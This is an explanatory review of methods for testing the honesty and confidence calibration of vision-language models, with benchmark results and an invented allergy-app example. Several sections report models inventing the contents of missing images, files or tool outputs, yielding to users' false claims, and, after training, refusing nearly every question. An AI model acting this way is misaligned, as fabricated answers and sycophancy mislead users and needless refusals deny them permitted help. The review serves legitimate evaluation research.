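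The average score was 6.1 for reasons and 7.0 for helpfulness. Llama-3.2-90B came last on both, despite having the highest refusal rate. Zhu and colleagues combine the three measures in an index. They first rescale each measure so that the worst model scores 0 and the best scores 1. The index is the model's lowest rescaled score, reduced further if its three scores are uneven. Any model that comes last on one measure therefore gets 0 overall. Llama-3.2-90B and QVQ-72B both get 0, although Llama-3.2-90B refused more than seven times as often.

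Models most often refused context-dependent questions and questions with false premises. They typically refused fewer than 5% of subjective questions, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a systemic shortcoming. That is debatable, because a model that says many people would find the elephants moving has not claimed to see anything that isn't there. A model that answered every subjective question and declined all the others would have an overall refusal rate of only 67%. Some context-dependent questions raise a similar problem, because "probably to drink" is a reasonable guess about the elephants and many users would prefer it to a refusal. Evaluators using MoHoBench should therefore report each question type separately and decide which types matter for the system's purpose.

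The researchers also degraded 250 of the images and asked five models 1,000 questions about them. Two kinds of random noise generally made the models refuse less often. Cutting the contrast to a fifth made some models refuse more often and others slightly less often. Zhu and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that noise leaves enough of a picture visible for a model to behave as though it understood the whole, while low contrast hides the details more evenly.

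If the effect of noise also occurs in current models, it matters for deployed use, because a model should be more cautious when the photograph is bad. The accuracy tests described earlier would not detect the problem, since these questions have no right answer. An evaluator should repeat the honesty test on blurred and badly lit photographs, including ones that don't show the ingredients.

### Developers' tests of missing inputs

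Developers also run their own tests of honesty. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test in which it removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Anthropic's June card covers two sets of 500 prompts. In one, the prompts ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool to do so. In the other, the prompts refer to something that isn't there, such as an earlier conversation, an attachment or the contents of an unfilled template. The table shows how often each model avoided inventing what was missing.

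| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Mythos 5 made something up on missing references 18% of the time, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos 5 being more inclined to attempt an answer, which also helped it get more factual questions right. The result also matters to the public because Claude Fable 5, the version on general release, is the same model with extra safeguards.

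These rates can't replace a test with missing photographs. Anthropic mentions missing attachments but doesn't say whether any were images, and it gives no separate rate for attachments. A model might notice that a contract is missing but still describe a missing picture, or the reverse.

The September card reports no separate missing-reference test. Instead, Anthropic scores "input hallucination", which means inventing or misrepresenting the content of files, tool outputs and earlier user messages, as part of an automated audit. In the audit, one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a judge model scores the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 did significantly better on input hallucination than previous Claude models. But the judge scores almost every transcript for every behaviour, including those where the behaviour is unlikely to arise, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing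 models and don't show how often a user with a missing file would be misled.

### Why published rates differ so much

OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 is 9%, whereas in the Stanford study by Asadi and colleagues, a group of models that included GPT-5 had mirage rates above 60% on average. Both results can be right, because the two tests differ in at least three ways.

CharXiv's questions are about scientific charts, while the Stanford questions range from licence plates to tissue slides, and a model may notice one kind of missing image more readily than another. The prompts also matter, since most mirage rates rose when Asadi and colleagues told the models to rely on the visual evidence.

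Scoring may explain a large part of the difference. OpenAI counted confident answers about images that did not exist. The mirage rate can also include confident general remarks that describe no image. Suppose 10 of 100 responses describe an imaginary chart, 30 explain in general terms how to read such a chart, and 60 point out that the chart is missing. The rate is 10% if only the descriptions count and 40% under the Stanford rule.

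So neither figure is GPT-5's general rate of inventing images. The fall from o3 to GPT-5 is more informative than either model's rate alone, because OpenAI tested both models on the same questions. To measure how much each difference matters, an evaluator could run one model on both sets of questions, with both prompts, and score every response both ways.

### When the user describes the image wrongly

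Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy. In visual sycophancy, the model agrees with a user's claim that the image contradicts. MoHoBench's false-premise questions come close to testing this because they assume something the image rules out, but the imagined user only assumes the blizzard and does not insist on it. A model may also accept the premise because it misread the image, so the refusal rate alone is not enough to tell whether it yielded to the user.

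Evaluators could adapt two designs from Anthropic's text-only tests. In one, the model gets a direct question ("Does X exist?") and an indirect question ("How is X usually applied?") about the same false premise, and receives credit only if it rejects the premise both times. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, reports honesty rates on false premises of 80.0% for that model, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the June results, Mythos 5 did better than Mythos Preview but worse than Opus 4.8.

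Anthropic considers it dishonest for a model to reject a premise when asked directly and then accept it when the user presupposes it. This is a reasonable interpretation if the model's direct answer is stable. But repeated runs show that a model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the evaluator should ask the direct question more than once.

In the other design, the user suggests a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem, either neutrally or with pressure to accept it. The score is how often the model still reaches the right answer. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same in both conditions. The score depends on ability as well as on whether the model yields to the user, because a model that can't solve the problem will fail whatever the user suggests. Asking the same question with no suggestion would separate the two.

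For the allergy app, an evaluator could ask about each photograph three times: with no claim from the user, with a true claim and with a false one. The relevant rate is

yielding rate = answers that change from right to the user's wrong claim / answers that were right without a claim

In an invented example, model A correctly reports milk on 900 labels when the user makes no claim. When the user says each product is dairy-free, A agrees for 90 of the 900, so its yielding rate is 10%. If repeating the neutral question would have produced the same error on 18 labels, the user's claim accounts for about 72 of the changes, or 8%. True claims serve as a control, because a model that contradicted every user would never yield to a false claim but would wrongly reject the true ones.

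A user who contradicts the label may still be right about the product. The manufacturer might have changed the recipe, for example, or the user might have photographed the wrong packet. The app should report what the label lists and point out the conflict, so the scoring shouldn't require it to declare the user wrong.

### Honest and needless refusals

Training can easily raise a model's refusal rate. Zhu and colleagues trained three small models on examples of good refusals, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples to discourage excessive refusing. One method, supervised fine-tuning, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate on 1,320 unanswerable questions from 28.9% to 98.9%. The model's accuracy on the college-level benchmark MMMU barely changed, from 50.9% to 49.8%, so it could apparently still answer ordinary questions. But the score for its reasons for refusing fell from 7.0 to 3.1,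 close to the score for giving no reason.

Another version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on COCO images with a different method, direct preference optimisation. When tested on images from HaloQuest, it refused 99.9% of the unanswerable questions, more than any other version in that comparison. But its MMMU accuracy was only 17.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The model may have learned to refuse almost everything, or the scoring software may have been unable to read its answers. In either case, an evaluator who looked only at the refusal rate would have picked this version as the most honest.

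Models A and B pose the same problem in a milder form. In these invented results, "answers anyway" covers every response that does not state that the photograph is missing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph missing: says so | 55% | 70% |
| Photograph missing: answers anyway | 45% | 30% |
| Answerable question: refuses | 0% | 4% |

B looks more honest from the first row, and A looks more useful from the last. The choice depends on how often photographs are missing. For every 1,000 requests, the models would produce these errors:

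| Missing photographs | A answers anyway | B answers anyway | A refuses needlessly | B refuses needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 39 |
| 200 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 32 |

If 20 photographs are missing, B avoids three unsupported answers at the cost of 39 needless refusals, or 13 for each answer avoided. If 200 are missing, the cost is about one refusal for each. More generally, if a share m of the photographs are missing, B is the better choice when an unsupported answer is more than

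0.04(1 − m) / 0.15m

times as bad as a needless refusal.

The allergy app's worst failure is to deny an allergen that is present, and not every unsupported answer does that. If one in ten does, and 20 in every 1,000 photographs are missing, B prevents one such denial for about every 130 needless refusals. Many people with a serious allergy would accept that trade. But users who get too many refusals may stop using the app and guess instead, and neither rate measures that harm.

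Subtracting the rate of needless refusals from the rate of honest ones gives a single score, 55 points for A and 66 for B. This score is useful because it gives 0 to a model that always refuses or refuses at random. But it ignores how often photographs are missing and how serious each error is, so it can't replace the two rates.

The rates also depend on the app's instructions. Telling A to check that it can see a label might raise its honest refusals to 75% while adding only 1% of needless ones, and A would then be better than B on both measures. An evaluator should therefore try several instructions with each model, and compare them at similar rates of needless refusal, before concluding that one model is more honest.

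The test should require a model to look at the photograph to know whether to refuse. Many of MoHoBench's subjective and vague questions can be recognised from their wording, so a model could decline them without looking at the picture. For the allergy app, the evaluator could photograph the front and back of each packet, with the ingredients list visible only on the back, and ask "Does the ingredients list include milk?" about both. A model that always answers or always refuses will get exactly half of the photographs wrong, because answering about the front counts as wrong even if the model can guess the ingredients from the product's name.

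## Measuring whether confidence matches correctness

A model can decline to answer a question, or an app can withhold every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold protects a shopper with an allergy only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so evaluators compare confidence with correctness question by question.

### Where a confidence value comes from

Before choosing each token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities can measure confidence. For answers of several tokens, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) averages the token probabilities. This takes no extra runs of the model, but it measures confidence in the wording as well as the content. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk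 and colleagues, 2022) points out that synonyms can split the probability, so a model's confidence may look low only because the probability is divided between "sofa" and "couch".

The evaluator can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer, but some models seldom do so. In trials by Ferdous, the small model SmolVLM gave a readable number for only one of five questions, even with the best of three prompts.

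Repeating the question gives another kind of evidence, since an unsure model will often change its answer. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, asked each multiple-choice question ten times and calculated

confidence = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy of the ten answers (a measure of how spread out they are) and K is the number of options. Ten identical answers give 1, even if all ten are wrong. The result is not a probability of being right. If a model picks the right one of four options in 70% of runs and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the formula gives only 0.32.

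A model can also judge a finished answer. With one prompt in *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model receives an audio recording, a question and a proposed answer, and must reply with one word, "true" or "false".

The choice of confidence measure often depends on how evaluators access the model. Models that evaluators run on their own computers expose every logit. Commercial interfaces vary, and some return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position. The calibration test that Raza and colleagues recommend needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work when an interface withholds them. Evaluators can still use stated percentages, repeated answers and true-or-false judgements. For this reason, Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025), whose work Ferdous describes, used stated confidence for GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus.

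### How to score confidence

The most common score is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and calculates

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A low ECE rewards confidence that is right on average within each bin. The Brier score works on single answers instead:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

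where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rewards both accurate percentages and a clear separation between right and wrong answers.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means confidence gives no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence value would leave AUROC unchanged.

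A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as the app lowers its confidence threshold and answers more questions. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The area under the curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The area depends on accuracy as well as on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, because risk at full coverage is the ordinary error rate.

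Suppose model A answers 1,000 questions and gets 840 right. The table shows scores for three invented sets of confidence values for those answers. The second and third sets each use two values. A gives the higher value to 800 answers, of which 760 are right, and the lower value to the other 200, of which 80 are right.

| A's confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Area under risk-coverage curve |
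|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% every time | 0 | 0.134 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| 95% or 40% | 0 | 0.086 | 0.83 | 0.062 |
| 60% or 10% | 0.34 | 0.202 | 0.83 | 0.062 |

A model that reports 84% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated if 84% of its answers are correct, but the app can't use that number to choose which answers to withhold. The 60% and 10% values are badly calibrated, yet they distinguish doubtful answers as well as the 95% and 40% values do. They still get the worst Brier score of the three sets, so an evaluator who wants to set a threshold should look at AUROC or the risk-coverage curve first.

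### Calibrated models that can't spot their errors

Real models come close to the first row. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested Qwen2-VL models on 100 photographs of food, with four possible names for each dish. The test used each photograph undamaged and with six kinds of damage, such as blur and glare, at three strengths. The 2-billion-parameter model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. The model was right about 90% of the time, and its stated confidence was nearly always about 90%. Its token probabilities had a worse ECE (0.053) but a far better AUROC (0.95) on the same answers.

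Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found the same combination in the newer Qwen3-VL-4B. On the benchmark A-OKVQA, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.584. On nine other benchmarks, its ECE ranged from 0.254 to 0.794 and its AUROC never exceeded 0.615. The low ECE on A-OKVQA may therefore mean only that the model's usual level of confidence happened to match its accuracy there.

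AUROC is unreliable when there are few wrong answers. In the two-model study by Ferdous, Qwen2-VL-2B got 99 of 100 clean photographs right, so its AUROCs of 0.92 for token probabilities and 0.49 for stated confidence both depend on a single error. The reported confidence intervals don't reveal this, because resampling the same 100 answers can't show where a different error would have ranked. The gap persists in conditions with seven or eight errors, which are better evidence. Under heavy motion blur, for example, the AUROC was 0.96 for token probabilities and 0.57 for stated confidence.

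How a developer deploys a model can also affect its confidence. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous compressed the 2-billion-parameter model to 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.95 to 0.80, and the share of replies with a readable percentage fell from 99% to 64%. Testing only accuracy would have missed most of the damage. A compressed 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.98 for token probabilities but only 0.69 for stated confidence. These are small models from 2024 and the photographs cover one subject, so the gap between the two measures may be narrower in current commercial models. Outsiders can't check this where the interface hides the token probabilities.

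### Effective reliability

Risk and coverage are two numbers, and a model can improve one by sacrificing the other. Whitehead and colleagues combined them in a score called effective reliability. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses c points:

effective reliability = (right answers − c × wrong answers) / all questions

In the original version, an answer that only a few human annotators gave earns part of a point, and only a completely wrong answer incurs the penalty.

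On the invented label test, A answers all 1,000 questions and gets 840 right. B would get 780 right if it answered everything, but the app withholds B's 200 least confident answers, and 740 of the remaining 800 are right. The last row shows A with the 95% and 40% confidence values from the earlier table and a threshold set between them.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 10 |
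|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answering everything | 840 | 160 | 0 | 0.68 | −0.76 |
| B, answering everything | 780 | 220 | 0 | 0.56 | −1.42 |
| B, with a threshold | 740 | 60 | 200 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| A, with a threshold | 760 | 40 | 200 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A without a threshold and B with one score the same at c = 1, and B scores higher at any larger c. At c = 10, an app that never answered would score 0, which is higher than A's score. But B's lead comes entirely from its threshold, which removed 160 wrong answers and 40 right ones. If A's confidence is informative enough to support a threshold too, A again scores higher than B. An evaluator should therefore give both models the option to abstain before comparing them.

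Whitehead and colleagues tested four models on VQA v2, a set of questions about everyday photographs. The table below shows the scores for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four. The last column is the share of questions the model answered at c = 100.

| CLIP-ViL | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 | Coverage, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everything | 0.48 | −1.53 | −21.63 | 100% |
| Threshold on its own probabilities | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 7% |
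| Threshold from a separately trained network | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 11% |
| Abstaining on exactly the wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 78% |

The separate network used CLIP-ViL's internal representations of the image, question and answer to predict whether the answer was right. When Whitehead and colleagues gave it only the image or only the question, it was nearly useless at low levels of risk. The models are too old for these scores to describe current ones, but the results show that a model can be much less useful than its accuracy suggests when errors have serious consequences. With thresholds on their own probabilities, CLIP-ViL could answer 6.8% of questions while keeping its error rate at 1%, while the less accurate ViLBERT could answer 7.5%.

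### Setting the cost of an error

The value of c is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, both compared with giving no answer. It implies a threshold. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, so the app should answer only when

p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% for c = 1, 91% for c = 10 and 99% for c = 100. The app can apply these thresholds directly only if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Otherwise, the evaluator has to find the best threshold on a separate set of labelled questions, as Whitehead and colleagues did.

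For the allergy app, a right answer may save the shopper a minute of reading small print, while a false assurance could cause a serious reaction. A false warning costs much less, because the shopper just puts the packet back. Suppose the evaluator decides that a false assurance does 200 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and a false warning twice as much. If one wrong answer in ten is a false assurance, the average cost is

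c = 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 2 = 21.8

This average would underrate a model whose errors are nearly all false warnings. It is better to count the two kinds of error separately and weight each by how serious it is.

Abstaining may also do harm, for example if the shopper guesses when the app declines to answer. If a is the harm from abstaining and h is the harm from a wrong answer, both as multiples of the benefit of a right answer, the evaluator can keep the original formula by setting c = (h − a) / (1 + a). With h = 10, raising a from 0 to 1 lowers c from 10 to 4.5 and the threshold from 91% to 82%.

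A high c makes the score unstable. At c = 100, one extra wrong answer in a test of 1,000 questions lowers the score by 0.1, so one mistake in the answer key can matter. Whitehead and colleagues manually checked the answers marked wrong at c = 100 and found that corrections changed the scores slightly but not the ranking. Evaluators can guard against this instability by using a larger test and reporting scores for several values of c, chosen in advance.

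### Confidence when the input gets worse

A threshold that works on clear photographs may fail on dark ones. In the two-model study by Ferdous, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22% on the darkest photographs, slightly below chance, but its average stated confidence fell by only 3 points, to 87%, and its average token probability by 6 points. The AUROC of its token probabilities dropped to 0.62, with a confidence interval that included 0.5.

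Correcting the model's confidence on clean photographs worsened its calibration on the darkest ones. Ferdous used temperature scaling, which multiplies the logits by one constant factor. The model was slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the correction raised its confidence everywhere. ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on the clean photographs and rose from 0.650 to 0.756 on the darkest ones.

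The size of the collapse is uncertain, however. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, which used the same collection and the same amount of darkening as Ferdous, the same model at full precision got 60% of the darkest photographs right. The two studies chose their prompts separately, and *Bigger or Cheaper?* took extra care to accept answers that ignored the requested format. Either difference might explain part of the gap.

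The second study also tested a fixed threshold. Ferdous set it so that each model would answer 90% of the clean photographs, then applied it unchanged to the damaged ones. Both models in this table use 4-bit precision, and the last column is calculated from the other results.

| Model | Photographs | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Effective reliability, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Clean | 90% | 98% | 0.68 |
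| | Darkest | 48% | 88% | −0.18 |
| | Strongest glare | 65% | 82% | −0.67 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Clean | 90% | 100% | 0.90 |
| | Darkest | 39% | 100% | 0.39 |
| | Strongest glare | 44% | 100% | 0.44 |

The larger model became less confident as the photographs got worse, so the app would have withheld more answers instead of giving wrong ones. The smaller model also lost confidence, but not on the photographs it got wrong. Ferdous concludes that the larger model's threshold is safe to carry over. But finding no errors in only 39 answers to the darkest photographs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, which would matter at c = 10.

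Larger models do not always respond as much to damaged images. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, damaged the important parts of images in a mathematics benchmark and measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence from its token probabilities. Confidence fell slightly when they added noise or covered part of the image, and rose slightly when they changed the viewpoint or pixelated it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.65 on the original images and between 0.65 and 0.66 on the damaged ones. Training on pairs of clean and noisy images made confidence drop more than four times as much under noise. But the ECE on the original images fell only to 0.62, so a model can learn to lower its confidence when an image is noisy and still be far too confident.

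MedQ-Deg covers more recent commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has 24,894 questions about medical images, with two levels of image damage that three radiologists helped to set. Liu and colleagues calculate confidence from repeated answers, then subtract accuracy to measure overconfidence. They report that overconfidence grew with damage across the 40 models, and compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability.

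The comparison exaggerates the result. Accuracy fell by only 3.0 points, to 36.6%, averaged over six kinds of medical task. A model meets the criterion if its accuracy falls at all and its overconfidence does not shrink. The confidence value is not a probability, so the difference between it and accuracy is also hard to interpret for any one model. The direction of change is more informative. Like the other studies, it suggests that confidence falls too little when images get worse.

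Removing an input is a stronger test. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (2026) reports that removing the recording weakened the ability of uncertainty measures to separate right answers from wrong ones much more than removing the question did. It also changed which measures worked best. This suggests that the measures depend partly on the sound, even though earlier work cited in the study found that audio models keep 60% to 72% of their performance without it.

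A well-calibrated model can still have some confidence in its answers when the photograph is missing. On the four-option label test, A got 60% right without the photographs, so if it were calibrated, its confidence across all its answers would average 60%. Evaluators who let the model guess should compare its confidence with its accuracy without the photographs. If the model is supposed to report a missing photograph, the refusal tests described earlier apply instead.

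### Whether training makes confidence more informative

Developers can train a model to state better-calibrated confidence. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to give one confidence score for how well they saw the image and another for how well they reasoned. It combines the two so that a low score on either lowers the result. For example, 0.9 for vision and 0.3 for reasoning give 0.45. Xiao and colleagues report better calibration on thirteen benchmarks and on benchmarks unlike the training data.

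Yang and colleagues tested this method on ten benchmarks and also found large gains. For Qwen3-VL-8B, average ECE fell from 0.402 to 0.081 and average AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.768. To test whether the model's confidence depended on what it had just written, they hid its own reasoning and answer from it. The trained model's average confidence rose by about 2 points, while the untrained model's fell by about 8. In the 4B version, 57% of the trained model's reasoning contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", but confidence did not systematically fall after them. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question, without checking each answer.

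Their tests hid only what the model had written, so they don't establish that the model ignores the picture. It may have based its confidence directly on the image and the question. An evaluator can test this by changing the photograph and keeping everything else the same. For the allergy app, the evaluator could ask the same question about one packet with the ingredients list sharp, blurred and out of frame. If confidence stays the same while accuracy falls, the model has probably learned how hard label questions usually are, and a confidence threshold will not catch the photographs it can't read.

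## Whether models that generalise better are also more trustworthy

A model that performs well on unfamiliar photographs isn't necessarily honest or well calibrated, so an evaluator can't test only the first property and infer the others. More capable models score higher on many tests of trustworthiness, but many of those tests reward accuracy itself. Models with similar accuracy can still differ in how well they detect their own errors.

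### A benchmark that measures both

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured generalisation and trustworthiness on the same models. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, trains a model on data from some domains (settings) and tests it on a domain that was not in the training data. In the dataset HAC, for example, a model learns seven actions, such as eating and running, from clips of people and animals, and is tested on cartoons. The other five datasets cover actions in three kitchens, faults in a motor running at four speeds, and the sentiment of speakers in English and Chinese videos. The study compared nine training methods and trained 7,402 networks in all.

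The simplest method, ERM (empirical risk minimisation), pools the training data and minimises the average error. The other eight methods add techniques meant to help with new domains, but they did little better than ERM once every method had the same data, networks and tuning budget. On HAC with video and sound, the best method beat ERM by two points, and a different random seed changed most results by one or two points. Models trained on the test domain reached 92.8%.

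Two further tests on HAC concern trustworthiness. One measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The other measures how well the model separates HAC clips from clips in the kitchen dataset, which it should recognise as unlike anything it learned. Both use AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Accuracy in new domain | Loss when video is blurred | Detecting own errors | Detecting unfamiliar inputs |
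|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | 71.0% | 8.7 points | 0.811 | 0.554 |
| SimMMDG | 70.8% | 12.8 points | 0.826 | 0.618 |
| MBCD | 70.2% | 8.2 points | 0.805 | 0.588 |
| JAT | 69.8% | 12.2 points | 0.815 | 0.592 |
| CMRF | 69.4% | 9.9 points | 0.790 | 0.595 |
| ERM | 68.9% | 8.8 points | 0.812 | 0.568 |
| RNA-Net | 68.8% | 8.6 points | 0.802 | 0.548 |
| GMP | 68.7% | 8.0 points | 0.802 | 0.554 |
| NEL | 67.9% | 11.2 points | 0.813 | 0.566 |

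CMRF is competitive in accuracy and came first when the researchers added a third input that records movement between frames. But it came last at detecting its own errors, though second at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Dong and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not guarantee trustworthiness, and that the two kinds of detection are separate abilities.

CMRF itself is weak evidence for this. The nine scores for detecting errors span less than four points and have no error margins, and on the motor data CMRF came fourth at detecting its own errors and fifth at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A comparison of all nine methods is more informative. These correlations are calculated from the published results:

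| Dataset | Accuracy and detecting own errors | Accuracy and detecting unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| HAC | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Motor faults | 0.78 | 0.06 |

With only nine methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the four correlations does, and it comes from a single pair of motor speeds. The benchmark therefore shows that an evaluator can't safely infer accuracy from trustworthiness or vice versa, though it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. SimMMDG was best at both kinds of detection on HAC, but it also lost the most accuracy when the video was blurred, and it was the worst at detecting its own errors on the motor data.

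The two goals can also conflict. When the new domain was cartoons, all nine methods scored between 0.34 and 0.46 at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is worse than chance. The models rated the kitchen clips as more familiar than the cartoons, perhaps because the training clips also showed real scenes. A system that used these ratings to reject unfamiliar inputs would discard the cartoons it is supposed to handle and accept the kitchen clips.

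The effect of removing an input depended heavily on which input it was. Without video, the nine methods lost between 36.5 and 43.9 points on HAC. Without sound, they lost between 0.3 and 3.2 points on average, and eight of the nine became more accurate when the new domain was people. A stronger audio encoder did not help, since it reached only 28.5% from sound alone. The inputs that mattered also varied by task. On the motor data, vibration mattered more than sound for most methods. When models trained on English videos were tested in Chinese, removing the text never made them worse at telling positive from negative sentiment.

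Sound alone may not reveal what someone is doing, so a large drop in accuracy without video does not by itself show that a model is untrustworthy. Trust depends on whether the model's confidence also drops, but the benchmark reports only accuracy for this test.

### How far these results apply to general assistants

The networks in MMDG-Bench are small classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. Dong and colleagues also tried two kinds of general model, CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, without training them on the benchmark.

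| Model | HAC | Kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, largest version | 91.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 74.7% | 39.7% |
| ERM | 68.9% | 59.8% |
| Best specialised method | 71.0% | 64.9% |

The general models did far better on HAC and far worse in the kitchens, where actions such as "put" and "take" are similar. Cartoons and animals are common on the web, so HAC is probably not a new domain for CLIP or Qwen2.5-VL. Broader training data also helped the small networks. ERM gained 8.5 points in the kitchens when it was trained on two kitchens instead of one, while switching to the best specialised method added only 5.1.

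The rankings and the sizes of the losses are therefore weak evidence about commercial assistants. The warning that accuracy can stay the same while confidence becomes less informative does apply more widely, since the same happened to a general model when Ferdous compressed Qwen2-VL. The low correlations may not apply to assistants, which vary much more than the nine methods compared here. Those methods all share the same networks, so their accuracies on HAC differ by only three points, and correlations are usually weaker among models that are so alike. MMDG-Bench also has no error-detection results for CLIP or Qwen2.5-VL, so it can't show whether their higher accuracy on HAC came with better confidence.

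### Capability and trustworthiness across 30 models

Zhang and colleagues compared 30 widely varying assistants, seven proprietary and 23 open. Their benchmark, MultiTrust-X, has 32 tasks covering five aspects of trustworthiness, from truthfulness to privacy. The average trustworthiness score had a correlation of 0.69 with general capability, measured by two broad tests of image understanding, MME and MMBench.

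The squared correlation is 0.48, so a linear fit on capability accounts for about half the variance in trustworthiness. However, predicting each model's trustworthiness from its capability would give errors only about 28% smaller than predicting the average score for every model.

The correlation also provides little evidence about generalisation, because MME and MMBench measure ordinary accuracy. Part of it comes from overlap between the tests, since some of the truthfulness tasks involve recognising objects and scenes, and the researchers list MME among the sources they adapted. Among the more detailed scores, those for truthfulness, avoiding toxic output and recognising private information were related to one another, but most of the others were only weakly correlated.

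The models also differ in age and type of developer, which probably raises the correlation. Early models were weak at most things, while later ones had both better vision and more safety training. Proprietary developers also tend to invest more in safety training. The seven proprietary models averaged 69.9 out of 100 for trustworthiness and the 23 open ones 53.6. Differences between groups can create a correlation even when capability and trustworthiness are unrelated within each group. For example, if one of two equally large groups scores two within-group standard deviations higher on both, the correlation across all the models will be 0.5.

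Scores vary within the groups, however. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 59.6, below five of the open models. The best open model on release, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 66.3, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to extensive safety training. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 0.69 figure may not hold for current ones.

### Tests that mostly reward capability

A trustworthiness test can correlate with capability because capable models behave better, or because the test is largely another test of capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely common safety tests for language models follow capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the scores on a common scale, and combined them:

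capability score = Σⱼ wⱼ zⱼ

where zⱼ is the model's standardised score on test j and the weights wⱼ are chosen so that the combined score separates the models as much as possible (the first principal component). This one number captured 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A positive value means that more capable models looked safer.

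| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval: equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy: not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They point out that pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675. The trustworthiness score in MultiTrust-X is about as closely related to capability as those tests are to each other, though the models and the type of correlation differ.

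For calibration, the correlation with accuracy depended almost entirely on the measure. It was 0.96 in language models and 0.99 in image classifiers for the Brier score, but only 0.20 and 0.15 for a measure of calibration error similar to ECE. In the label test, if model A always states 84% confidence and model B always states 78%, matching their accuracies, neither has any calibration error. But A's Brier score is 0.134 and B's is 0.172, so A looks better only because it is more accurate. A study that used the Brier score to test whether accurate models are better calibrated would therefore probably find that they are.

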